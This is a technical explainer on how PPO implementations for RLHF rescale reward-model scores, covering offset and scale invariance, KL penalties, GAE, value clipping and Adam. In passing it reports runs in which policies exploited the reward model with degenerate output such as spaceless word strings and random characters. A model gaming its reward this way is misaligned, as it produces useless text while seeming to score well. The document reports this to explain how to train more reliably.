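# Reward normalization in practical PPO implementations for language models

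## How a reward model's score becomes a PPO update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce responses people prefer. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a single number, its score. The language model, which researchers call the policy in this role, then samples responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses their scores to make the well-rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models.

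Reward model scores have no natural zero or unit, so a score of 2 can indicate a poor response under one reward model and an excellent one under another. But PPO uses the numerical values of the scores when it subtracts penalties from them and trains another network to predict them. Implementations therefore tend to shift or rescale values between the reward model and the weight update, though they do so at different points.

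### What human comparisons fix and what they leave open

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, has given way to a linear layer with a single output. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response a labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the one the labeler rejected. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

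The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their strengths. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out, adding the same constant $c$ to every score therefore changes nothing:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c\big) - \big(r(x,y_l)+c\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$
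$$\text{so}\quad -\log\sigma\big((r(x,y_w)+c) - (r(x,y_l)+c)\big) = \mathcal{L}.$$

Adding a constant to every score leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, so no gradient raises or lowers the general level of the scores. That level depends arbitrarily on the initial weights and the path training took. The constant may even differ between prompts, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Having labelers choose among more than two responses does not fix the level either. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four responses and trained on $e^{r(x,y_b)} / \sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$, where $y_b$ is the response picked. Adding $c$ to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels.

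Doubling every score does change the loss. Score differences are log odds, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 to 88%. The size of these differences therefore depends on the reward model's confidence. A model that can barely tell good summaries from bad ones reaches its lowest loss with small differences, while a more accurate one spreads its scores out. If a model already orders every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by 1.1 lowers the loss further, so longer training can stretch the scale without changing any rankings. Scores collected over many prompts also differ because each prompt has its own free constant, which the comparisons don't determine.

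Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published figures that show both effects. They reproduced an OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts and trained reward models of three sizes, each with four random seeds:

| Reward model size (parameters) | Mean score (± deviation across seeds) | Standard deviation of scores (± deviation across seeds) |
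|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, changing only the seed moved the mean score by more than the typical spread of scores within one model. The spread was far more reproducible, though it did change with model size. This is roughly what we would expect from the loss, which constrains differences between scores but does not constrain their overall level.

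The problem was more pressing for Ziegler and colleagues. In their online experiments, they trained the reward model once before PPO and retrained it 19 times during PPO, each time with a freshly randomized final layer. Without a correction, the reward's zero point and scale would have changed after every retraining.

### From one score to a reward for every token

A PPO step begins with a batch of prompts (512 in Huang and colleagues' setup). The policy samples a response to each, token by token, and the reward model reads the prompt together with the finished response. Its linear layer outputs a number at every position, but only the number at the last token counts as the score, because the training loss used only that one. The other outputs can look strange. In one summary that Huang and colleagues print, the output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token.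 A response that never reaches an EOS token has no meaningful score, and in that case many implementations substitute a fixed score or deduct a fixed amount.

The score alone would be a risky target, since the policy can find text that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let the response have $T$ tokens, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to token $t$ after the prompt and the tokens before it. The per-token reward is

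$$r_t = -\beta\,(\log p_t - \log q_t) + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each token's reward includes a KL penalty for that token, and the reward model's entire score is added at the last token. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this method, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the usual one.

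The divergence is never negative, but the term for a single token can be. When the policy gives a token less probability than the reference model does, that token receives a small bonus. The sign is easy to get wrong. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a widely used guide to OpenAI's 2019 code, gives an example with three tokens whose log probabilities have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. Its text adds β times these numbers to the rewards when it should subtract them. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation page for PPO in its TRL library, correctly subtracts the term.

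### From rewards to advantages

Nearly all of the reward comes at the end, yet PPO has to decide which tokens deserve credit for it. For this it uses a value model, or critic, a network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Write $V_t$ for its prediction just before token $t$, with $V_{T+1}=0$ because nothing follows the last token. The prediction error at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

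It is positive when the token brought more reward, or better prospects, than the value model had predicted. The discount factor $\gamma$ can make distant rewards count for less; the language-model pipelines here set it to 1. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the errors from token $t$ onward with shrinking weights:

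$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

The result is the token's advantage. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate value predictions cancel, and the advantage is all the reward still to come minus $V_t$. This estimate is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later token. With $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ remains, which is much less noisy but wrong whenever the value model is wrong. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, which is also the default in TRL.

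In this example, the response to a question about a library's opening hours has four tokens, "Only until noon" and the EOS token. All numbers are invented. The score is 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.05, $\gamma$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.95, and the value predictions are given.

| Token | Log probability, policy minus reference | Per-token reward $r_t$ | Value $V_t$ | Error $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat{A}_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
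| Only | 0.2 | −0.01 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| until | −0.4 | 0.02 | 2.0 | −0.98 | −0.12 |
| noon | 1.0 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| (EOS) | 0.6 | 1.97 | 1.6 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The reward at the last token is the score minus that token's penalty, 2.0 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 1.97. The advantages are computed from the last token backward. The EOS token's advantage is 1.97 − 1.6 = 0.37. For "noon", the error is −0.05 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.55, and adding 0.95 × 0.37 gives an advantage of 0.90. The value model's prediction fell from 2.0 to 1.0 after "until", which gives that token a large negative error, but the tokens after it offset most of that error, so its advantage is −0.12.

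### The two losses

The advantages now weight the policy update. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch (Huang and colleagues went over each batch four times), so the policy soon differs from the one that sampled the responses. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability the current policy gives token $t$ divided by the probability it had at sampling time. The clipped policy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\,\text{mean}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

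with $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose that after some steps "noon" has become 30% more probable, so that $\rho = 1.3$. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.90 = 1.17 and the clipped one 1.2 × 0.90 = 1.08. The minimum picks 1.08, which no longer depends on the policy, and this token stops pushing its own probability up. If "until" has also become 30% more probable, the minimum picks the unclipped term, −0.16, and the gradient goes on pushing that probability down. Clipping removes the incentive to move further in the direction the advantage favors; it does not prevent corrections.

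The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the policy with itself a few gradient steps earlier and starts at 1 for every new batch, whereas the KL penalty compares the policy with the frozen reference model throughout training.

PPO trains the value model at the same time. The target at each token is $\hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_t$, where $V_t$ is the value predicted at sampling time. The basic loss is the squared error $(V_\phi(t) - \hat{G}_t)^2$, where $V_\phi(t)$ is the current prediction. In the example, the targets are 1.87, 1.88, 1.90 and 1.97, all close to the total reward of 1.93. Many implementations also clip this loss. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, gives the common form, which computes the loss again with the new prediction kept within $\varepsilon$ of the old one and uses the larger of the two losses. The total loss is the policy loss plus the value loss multiplied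 by a small weight, for which Huang and colleagues use 0.1.

The value model's targets are in the same units as the score. OpenAI initialized the value model from the reward model's weights in its summarization paper and in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI's 2019 code initialized the value head's weights to zero.

### Four places to rescale

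Suppose the linear layer had put out 3.4 for "Only until noon", and that the same reward model gives human-written reference texts an average score of 1.4. Adding a bias of −1.4 inside the reward model produces the 2.0 used in the example. This rescaling is built into the reward model before PPO starts, so PPO receives only the adjusted score. The 2019 code of Ziegler and colleagues had a multiplier in the reward model as well as a bias.

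Other implementations rescale the batch of scores after running the reward model and before adding the KL penalty. If the scores seen so far have a standard deviation of 1.6, dividing by it turns a score of 2.0 into 1.25. The last per-token reward, which includes the KL penalty, becomes 1.22. The three before it don't change because they contain no score. Implementations that clip extreme scores also do so at this stage.

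After combining the score and penalties into one sequence of per-token rewards, an implementation can also normalize those rewards. It pools one response's rewards, such as −0.01, 0.02, −0.05 and 1.97, with those of all the other responses in the minibatch and divides them by their common standard deviation. This rescales the penalties along with the score, whereas dividing only the batch of scores leaves the penalties unchanged. TRL offers this as an option that is off by default.

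An implementation normalizes the advantages last, just before computing the policy loss. It pools this response's advantages (0.67, −0.12, 0.90 and 0.37) with those of the other responses, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In verl, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning, the code computes the value targets before this step, so the normalization doesn't change the scale on which the value model learns.

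A pipeline can combine these rescaling steps. According to Hugging Face's guide, OpenAI's 2019 code rescaled the score inside the reward model, the per-token rewards and the advantages in the same run.

The terms "normalization", "scaling" and "whitening" are used inconsistently. In both the summarization paper and the InstructGPT paper, "normalizing" the reward model means only adding a bias. Ziegler and colleagues use the word for setting the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, while in Lambert's lecture it refers to an operation on a batch's advantages. "Scaling" can mean dividing by a standard deviation or multiplying by a hand-picked constant. "Whitening" usually implies a mean of zero, but OpenAI's whitening function has a setting that divides by the standard deviation and then adds the mean back, so its output need not average zero.

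From here on, *centering* means subtracting a constant so that a chosen set of scores averages zero. *Standardization* means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, whatever data they come from. *Running statistics* are a mean and standard deviation computed from scores accumulated during PPO training and updated at every batch. *Whitening* is standardization using only the current batch or minibatch, and any variant that keeps the mean is labeled as such. *Normalization* refers loosely to all of these operations. The *score* is the reward model's single number for a whole response before any KL penalty, and a *per-token reward* is what PPO receives after the penalty.

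## Which parts of PPO depend on the reward's offset and scale

In theory, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the best policy, and multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as changing β. Practical PPO departs from this, mainly because the value model has to learn the offset from data and several of PPO's constants are fixed numbers in the units of the score.

### The ideal optimum

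For a prompt $x$, PPO with a KL penalty tries to maximize the expected score minus β times the divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so both terms fit under one expectation:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y|x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

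$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in the form above. The result does not depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it both to learned reward models and to rewards for verifiably correct answers.

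If every score rises by $c$, the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ both gain a factor of $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A constant for each prompt is the only part of the reward that human comparisons leave completely undetermined, and it is also the only part that does not affect the ideal optimum.

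The reward's scale does affect the best policy. Multiplying every score by $a$ has the same effect as dividing β by $a$, since both turn $e^{r/\beta}$ into $e^{ar/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B a probability of 0.1, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β at 0.5, the two weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, so the best policy picks B 45% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores leaves this at 45%. Doubling the original scores to 0 and 2 raises it to 86%, as does halving β to 0.25 instead.

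This makes a value of β hard to interpret on its own. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 for all their model sizes, but the standard deviation of their reward models' scores was 1.36 at 2.8 billion parameters and 1.91 at 6.9 billion. Each nat of KL divergence (the unit when the logarithms are natural) lowers the reward by 0.05 points, which is 3.7% of a standard deviation for the smaller reward model and 2.6% for the larger. The larger model's reward therefore has about 1.4 times as much weight relative to the penalty.

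A β of 0.05 is also so small that, under the optimal policy, a score difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The optimal policy would produce the higher-scoring response more often even if the reference model wrote it a hundred million times less often. Real runs usually stop well before reaching such a policy. Huang and colleagues' runs started from the reference model and consisted of about 1,950 batches with four gradient steps each. The policy after those roughly 7,800 steps depends on the path training took as well as on the optimum, and the offset can affect that path.

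### What an offset does to the gradient

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability and receives a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The gradient for the first token's logit (the raw number behind its probability) is 0.5 times the reward when the policy picks that token and −0.5 times the reward when it picks the other. The two possible gradients are therefore 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the gradients to 5.5 and −5. Their mean is still 0.25, but their standard deviation rises to 5.25. When the gradient is averaged over 512 responses, its standard error rises from 0.011 to 0.23, almost as large as the mean gradient.

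Adding an offset to the reward doesn't change the expected gradient because, as Lambert explains, any quantity that doesn't depend on the chosen token contributes zero to it. Rafailov and colleagues write that the offset doesn't change PPO's optimal solution, but that without a correction the gradient could have high variance and learning could become unstable. They add that a learned value function can absorb the offset, though it may be difficult to train.

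PPO's clipping also depends on the sign of each token's advantage. It limits increases in the token's probability when the advantage is positive, and decreases when it is negative. A large offset can give every token's advantage the same sign, which changes which tokens are clipped and therefore also changes the average update.

All of these problems last only until the value model learns the offset. If γ is 1 and the score and every value prediction rise by the same $c$, then $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$ stays the same at every token, because the shift in $V_t$ is cancelled by the shift in $V_{t+1}$ or, at the last token, by the shift in the score.

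### How GAE spreads an offset the value model has not learned

Take a value model that predicts the current scores well, and add $c$ to every score without changing the value model. Only the last per-token reward contains the score, so only the last prediction error changes:

$$\delta_T \to \delta_T + c.$$

GAE then carries this error backward, shrinking it by a factor of γλ at every token:

$$\hat{A}_t \to \hat{A}_t + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,c.$$

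With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a response of 50 tokens receives the following errors:

| Token | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the advantage | 0.08c | 0.13c | 0.21c | 0.36c | 0.60c | 1.00c |

NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to another training library, uses the same γ and λ and also places the score at the last token, so the same numbers apply. In a 1,000-token response, only about the last 60 tokens would receive more than 5% of $c$. With λ = 1, every token would receive all of $c$.

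In the opening-hours example, the reward model's raw output for "Only until noon" was 3.4, and a bias of −1.4 brought the score down to 2.0. If someone forgot the bias and the value model's predictions were still based on centered scores, the four advantages would change from 0.67, −0.12, 0.90 and 0.37 to 1.87, 1.14, 2.23 and 1.77. PPO would then make the token "until" more probable instead of less, because its advantage would change from negative to positive.

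Subtracting the batch's average advantage doesn't fully remove the error. The error averages 0.37c across 50 tokens, so after the subtraction the last token's advantage is still 0.63c too high and the first token's is 0.29c too low.

The slope also pushes the policy toward shorter or longer responses. Suppose the policy could stop now or write 20 more tokens. If it stops, the EOS token's advantage includes the full $c$. If it continues, the advantage of the token it writes instead includes only $0.36c$, because the end is 20 tokens away. A positive offset therefore favors stopping early and a negative one favors continuing, in this case by $0.64c$. This is a bias, so larger batches do not average it out as they do the noise in the two-token example. It arises because λ is below 1, and it disappears once the value model has learned the offset.

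The value model learns the offset over several rounds, from the last token back to the first, because its targets, $\hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_t$, contain the same slope. In the first batch after the shift, the last token's target rises by $c$ but the first token's rises by only 0.08c. If the value model fitted these targets perfectly, the last token's error in the next batch would be zero, and the largest error, 0.38c, would be about 20 tokens before the end. The first token's error would rise from 0.08c to 0.21c and then to 0.26c before it began to fall.

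The size of $c$ at the start of training depends on how the implementation initializes the value model. OpenAI's 2019 code initializes the value head to zeros, so every initial prediction is 0 and the whole average score acts as an unlearned offset. If the policy's first responses scored 4.78 on average, as the validation texts did under Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward models, the last token's advantage would start almost 5 points too high. If the value model is instead a copy of the reward model, including its final layer's bias, any constant in that bias enters the score and all the value predictions equally, so it cancels exactly from the first batch.

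Centering can't solve a different problem with a value model copied from the reward model. At the earlier tokens, it starts with the reward model's outputs, which Huang and colleagues found to be almost always negative and which training must correct. Huang and colleagues still recommend this initialization, citing earlier work in which it improved the first policy gradients and reduced drift from the original model.

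### Constants in the units of the score

The effect of an offset fades as the value model learns, but a change of scale has a lasting effect wherever PPO uses a fixed number. The defaults in the table come from Hugging Face's documentation of TRL's PPO trainer. They could change soon because the trainer is in the experimental part of the library, where Hugging Face may change or remove anything in any release.

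| Setting | Default in TRL | Effect of multiplying all scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | The penalty has a tenth of its former weight relative to the score |
| Value clip range | 0.2 | The value model corrects a tenth as large a share of its error per batch |
| Value-loss coefficient | 0.1 | The value loss grows 100-fold, the policy loss tenfold or not at all |
| Gradient-norm limit | 1.0 | Gradients exceed the limit more often |
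| Adam's ε | 10⁻⁸ | ε is ten times smaller relative to the gradients |
| Missing-EOS penalty | none (1.0 in the documentation's examples) | A missing EOS token costs a tenth as much relative to the spread of scores |

The policy clip range, also 0.2, doesn't depend on the reward's scale because it limits a ratio of two probabilities, which has no units. The parameters γ and λ are also unitless.

**The value clip range.** The clipped value loss for one token is

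$$\max\Big[(V-\hat{G})^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-0.2,\,V_{\text{old}}+0.2)-\hat{G}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V$ is the current prediction and $V_{\text{old}}$ the one at sampling time. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be 0 and the target be 1. When the prediction has moved to 0.1, both terms equal 0.81 and the gradient keeps pushing it upward. When it has moved to 0.3, the first term is 0.49 and the second, computed from the clipped prediction of 0.2, is 0.64. The maximum picks 0.64, which no longer depends on $V$, so this token stops contributing to the gradient until the next batch.

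For scores with a standard deviation of 1, a target of 1 is a typical distance away. For scores with a standard deviation of 10, the typical distance is 10, but the clip still stops the gradient at 0.2:

| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of one standard deviation | 1 | 10 |
| Movement before the gradient stops | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of the error corrected per batch | 20% | 2% |
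| Batches needed to correct it | 5 | 50 |

These figures are approximate, because a single large gradient step can move a prediction by more than 0.2, and updates for other tokens can also move it through the shared weights. Fifty batches would be under 3% of a run as long as Huang and colleagues', but a quarter of a 200-batch run. During those batches, the advantages would contain the value model's error. With a standard deviation of 0.1, predictions would rarely need to move by 0.2, so the clip would have almost no effect.

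Programmers of reinforcement learning libraries have long known that value clipping depends on the reward's scale. In Stable Baselines, a general reinforcement learning library, *Source code for stable_baselines.ppo2.ppo2* has a comment at the clipping step that reads "this depends on the reward scaling", and users can turn the clipping off with a negative setting. The PPO loss for language models in PyTorch's documentation contains the same clip, with a fixed range in the units of the value predictions.

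The **KL coefficient**, β, is measured in points per nat. At 0.05, a drift of 20 nats subtracts one point from the reward, which is a full standard deviation if the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a tenth of one if they have a standard deviation of 10. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the policy drifted by around 50 and 85 nats, for penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points, or 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations of that reward model's scores. Even after this penalty, the two runs earned a higher total reward than the others. But their summaries had degenerated into strings of words without spaces, and a GPT judge preferred them to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. Raising β, or scaling down the scores at the same β, would have made the penalty larger relative to the scores.

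OpenAI's 2019 code adjusted the KL coefficient β during training. According to Huang and colleagues' guide to that code, the controller compares the measured KL divergence with a target, 6 nats in the tasks they reproduced, and limits the relative error $e$ to ±20%. It then multiplies β by $1 + e\,n/10{,}000$, where $n$ is the number of episodes since the last adjustment. If the scores doubled, β could double too and restore the balance between the score and the KL penalty, but this would take about 35,000 episodes at the maximum rate. A tenfold increase would take about 115,000. The controller can therefore compensate for a reward model with an unusual scale, but only slowly. TRL's current configuration has only a fixed coefficient.

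**Value-loss coefficient.** The value loss is a squared error, so multiplying all scores and predictions by $a$ multiplies the loss by $a^2$. The policy loss is proportional to the advantages, so it grows only by a factor of $a$, or stays the same if the implementation whitens them. If the policy and value model share layers, a large $a$ would therefore make the value loss dominate the gradients in those layers, and the coefficient of 0.1, tuned at the original scale, would no longer balance the two losses.

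TRL's trainer accepts a separate value model, and the coefficient has much less influence in that case. Each weight belongs to only one of the two networks, and Adam, the optimizer, largely cancels any constant factor in a weight's gradient. One remaining link between the networks is the gradient-norm limit, a setting that TRL's configuration inherits from the general training arguments of Hugging Face's Transformers library. When a trainer applies such a limit to both networks together, it shrinks every component of the combined gradient by the same factor if the gradient's length exceeds 1.0.

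Suppose the policy's gradient has a norm of 0.6 and the value model's has a norm of 0.5. Their combined norm is 0.78, below the clipping limit of 1. If the scores are ten times as large and the advantages are whitened, the policy's gradient norm stays at 0.6 while the value model's grows to about 50. Clipping then divides both gradients by about 50, which reduces the policy's gradient norm to 0.012 even though the two models share no weights. Whether this slows the policy's training depends on how Adam handles the smaller gradient.

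### Why Adam cancels a constant factor but not a changing one

Adam keeps two moving averages for every weight: $m$, an average of recent gradients, and $v$, an average of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

with learning rate $\alpha$ and a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. If the loss has been 10 times as large since the start of training, $m$ is 10 times as large, $v$ is 100 times as large and $\sqrt{v}$ is 10 times as large. Apart from ε, the factor cancels. For this reason a reward model with an unusually wide scale doesn't by itself require a different learning rate. It also means that a constant shrinking factor of 50 from the gradient-norm limit would leave the policy's updates nearly unchanged.

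The cancellation fails when the factor changes during training, because the two averages adapt at different speeds. With TRL's defaults, each step replaces 10% of $m$ but only 0.1% of $v$. Imagine a weight with a steady gradient, and let the scale of the loss jump tenfold or drop to a tenth. Relative to the normal update, the size of the step then develops as follows:

| Steps after the change | Loss 10 times as large | Loss a tenth as large |
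|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.16 |

After the jump, updates are briefly more than five times too large because $m$ has mostly adjusted to the new scale while $v$ still reflects the old one. After the drop, updates remain far too small for a long time. At four gradient steps per batch, 1,000 steps are 250 batches, an eighth of Huang and colleagues' training run.

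The gradient's scale can change during PPO when the reward model is replaced, when scores are divided by a standard deviation that is still settling, or when a gradient-norm limit shrinks some batches' gradients much more than others. Rescaling can also help if it keeps the spread of the advantages constant from batch to batch, so that Adam's averages of the gradient and the squared gradient reflect the same scale.

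Even a constant factor in the reward doesn't cancel completely, because of Adam's ε. Suppose a weight's typical gradient is 10⁻⁵ and ε is also 10⁻⁵, the value Huang and colleagues used for PPO. The update is then half of what it would be without ε. With scores ten times as large, it would be 91% of that size, or 1.8 times as large as before. With TRL's default ε of 10⁻⁸, the same change in scale would raise it only from 99.9% to 99.99%.

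An experiment on a different question suggests that gradients this small do occur in RLHF. While reproducing OpenAI's 2019 results, Huang and colleagues found that PyTorch and TensorFlow place ε differently in Adam's formula. In TensorFlow, ε stays at its set value, while the equivalent term in PyTorch starts at about 3% of that value and approaches it over a few thousand steps. They fed recorded queries, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code to each version and compared the policies after two epochs. Under PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL divergence between the new and old policies was about six times as large as in OpenAI's original run, and the policy clip took effect 4.4 times as often. The largest probability ratio was 1.81, compared with 1.23 in the original. A PyTorch implementation of TensorFlow's formula came close to the original on all of these measures.

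The experiment did not vary the reward scale, but changing ε could hardly have had such an effect if the gradients had been much larger than ε. Multiplying the loss by 10 is equivalent to dividing ε by 10, so at an ε of around 10⁻⁵, the reward scale can affect the size of the first updates even with Adam. The consequences may also be greater for larger models. In longer runs, GPT-2 performed about the same with both versions of Adam, while the larger GPT-2 XL had much higher spikes in KL divergence with PyTorch's version, up to 17.5 nats in one run.

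### Rescaling before or after the KL penalty

Because scale and β are interchangeable, the order of operations matters when an implementation divides by a standard deviation σ. Write $s$ for the score and $k$ for the response's total log-probability difference from the reference model. Dividing the score first and then subtracting the penalty gives

$$\frac{s}{\sigma} - \beta k = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(s - \beta\sigma k).$$

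Standardizing the score $s$ before subtracting the KL penalty $\beta k$ changes the effective KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$ in the score's original units. This change comes entirely from dividing by $\sigma$, since subtracting the mean only shifts the offset. Dividing after subtracting the penalty gives $(s-\beta k)/\sigma$, in which the coefficient is still $\beta$.

In the opening-hours example, the score is 2.0, $k$ is 1.4 and β is 0.05, so the penalty for the whole response is 0.07, or 3.5% of the score. Dividing the score by 1.6 before subtracting the penalty reduces the score to 1.25 but leaves the penalty at 0.07, which is now 5.6% of the score, so the effective β rises to 0.08. Dividing the total reward by 1.6 after the subtraction also scales the penalty, to 0.044, which is still 3.5% of 1.25.

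Implementations differ in whether they normalize before or after subtracting the KL penalty. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations standardize the score first. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened the per-token rewards after subtracting the penalty, and TRL's optional reward whitening does the same. The rule covers only the scaling done by whitening; a whitening function that also shifts the per-token rewards has a further effect.

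Standardizing the reward before applying the penalty preserves the old trade-off only if β is also divided by σ. For Huang and colleagues' largest reward model, which has a standard deviation of 1.91, β would drop from 0.05 to 0.026. If σ comes from running statistics or the current batch, it can change during training, so no single correction is enough. With β configured at 0.05, a fall in σ from 1.9 to 1.2 lowers the effective β from 0.095 to 0.06.

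Some implementations leave the KL penalty out of the rewards and add it directly to the loss. Lambert describes this as standard in GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model. In PPO with this arrangement, whitening the advantages again rescales the reward before the penalty is added, which changes the effective β.

The rule also makes it harder to interpret reports that standardization stabilized training. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes PPO runs on a 1.3-billion-parameter model that failed with raw scores. The policy soon learned to produce empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings, and the scores and KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then standardized the reward model's output so that it had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training. Training became much more stable, but it was slow,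 and the final model was no better than before PPO.

Standardization may have helped by removing an offset that the value model had not learned, or by bringing the scores into a range that suited the value clip. But if the raw scores had a standard deviation above 1 and β stayed the same, standardization also strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward, which would explain the smaller drift and the slow progress. A run with raw scores and a correspondingly higher β would have tested that explanation.

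## Setting the zero point from reference texts

An implementation can remove the reward's offset before PPO starts. It scores a fixed set of texts with the trained reward model, then shifts the reward by a constant so that their average score is zero. OpenAI did this in its 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers, but it changed the set of texts between papers, and only the 2019 version also set the scale.

### Gain and bias in the 2019 code

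Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model so that the pretrained language model's own responses had scores with mean 0 and variance 1. As the guide to their code by Huang and colleagues explains, the reward model's last step is

$$\text{score} = g\,r + b,$$

where $r$ is the raw output, $g$ the gain and $b$ the bias. The code first sets $g$ to 1 and $b$ to 0, so that it measures raw outputs. It then samples prompts from the task's dataset, generates responses with the pretrained model and computes the mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$ of their scores. Multiplying by a positive $g$ multiplies both statistics, while adding $b$ moves only the mean. To reach a target mean $\mu_T$ and a target standard deviation $\sigma_T$, the code therefore needs

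$$g\,\sigma_D = \sigma_T, \qquad g\,\mu_D + b = \mu_T,$$
$$\text{so}\quad g = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_D}, \qquad b = \mu_T - g\,\mu_D.$$

The guide writes this out for normal distributions, but it holds for scores of any distribution.

Suppose the pretrained model's answers to library questions have raw scores with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.6. For a target mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, the gain is 1/1.6 = 0.625 and the bias is −0.625 × 0.6 = −0.375. The answer "Only until noon" has a raw score of 3.4, so its normalized score is 0.625 × 3.4 − 0.375 = 1.75, or 1.75 standard deviations above the pretrained model's average. If the gain were left out of the second formula, the bias would be −0.6 and the average would be −0.225 instead of 0.

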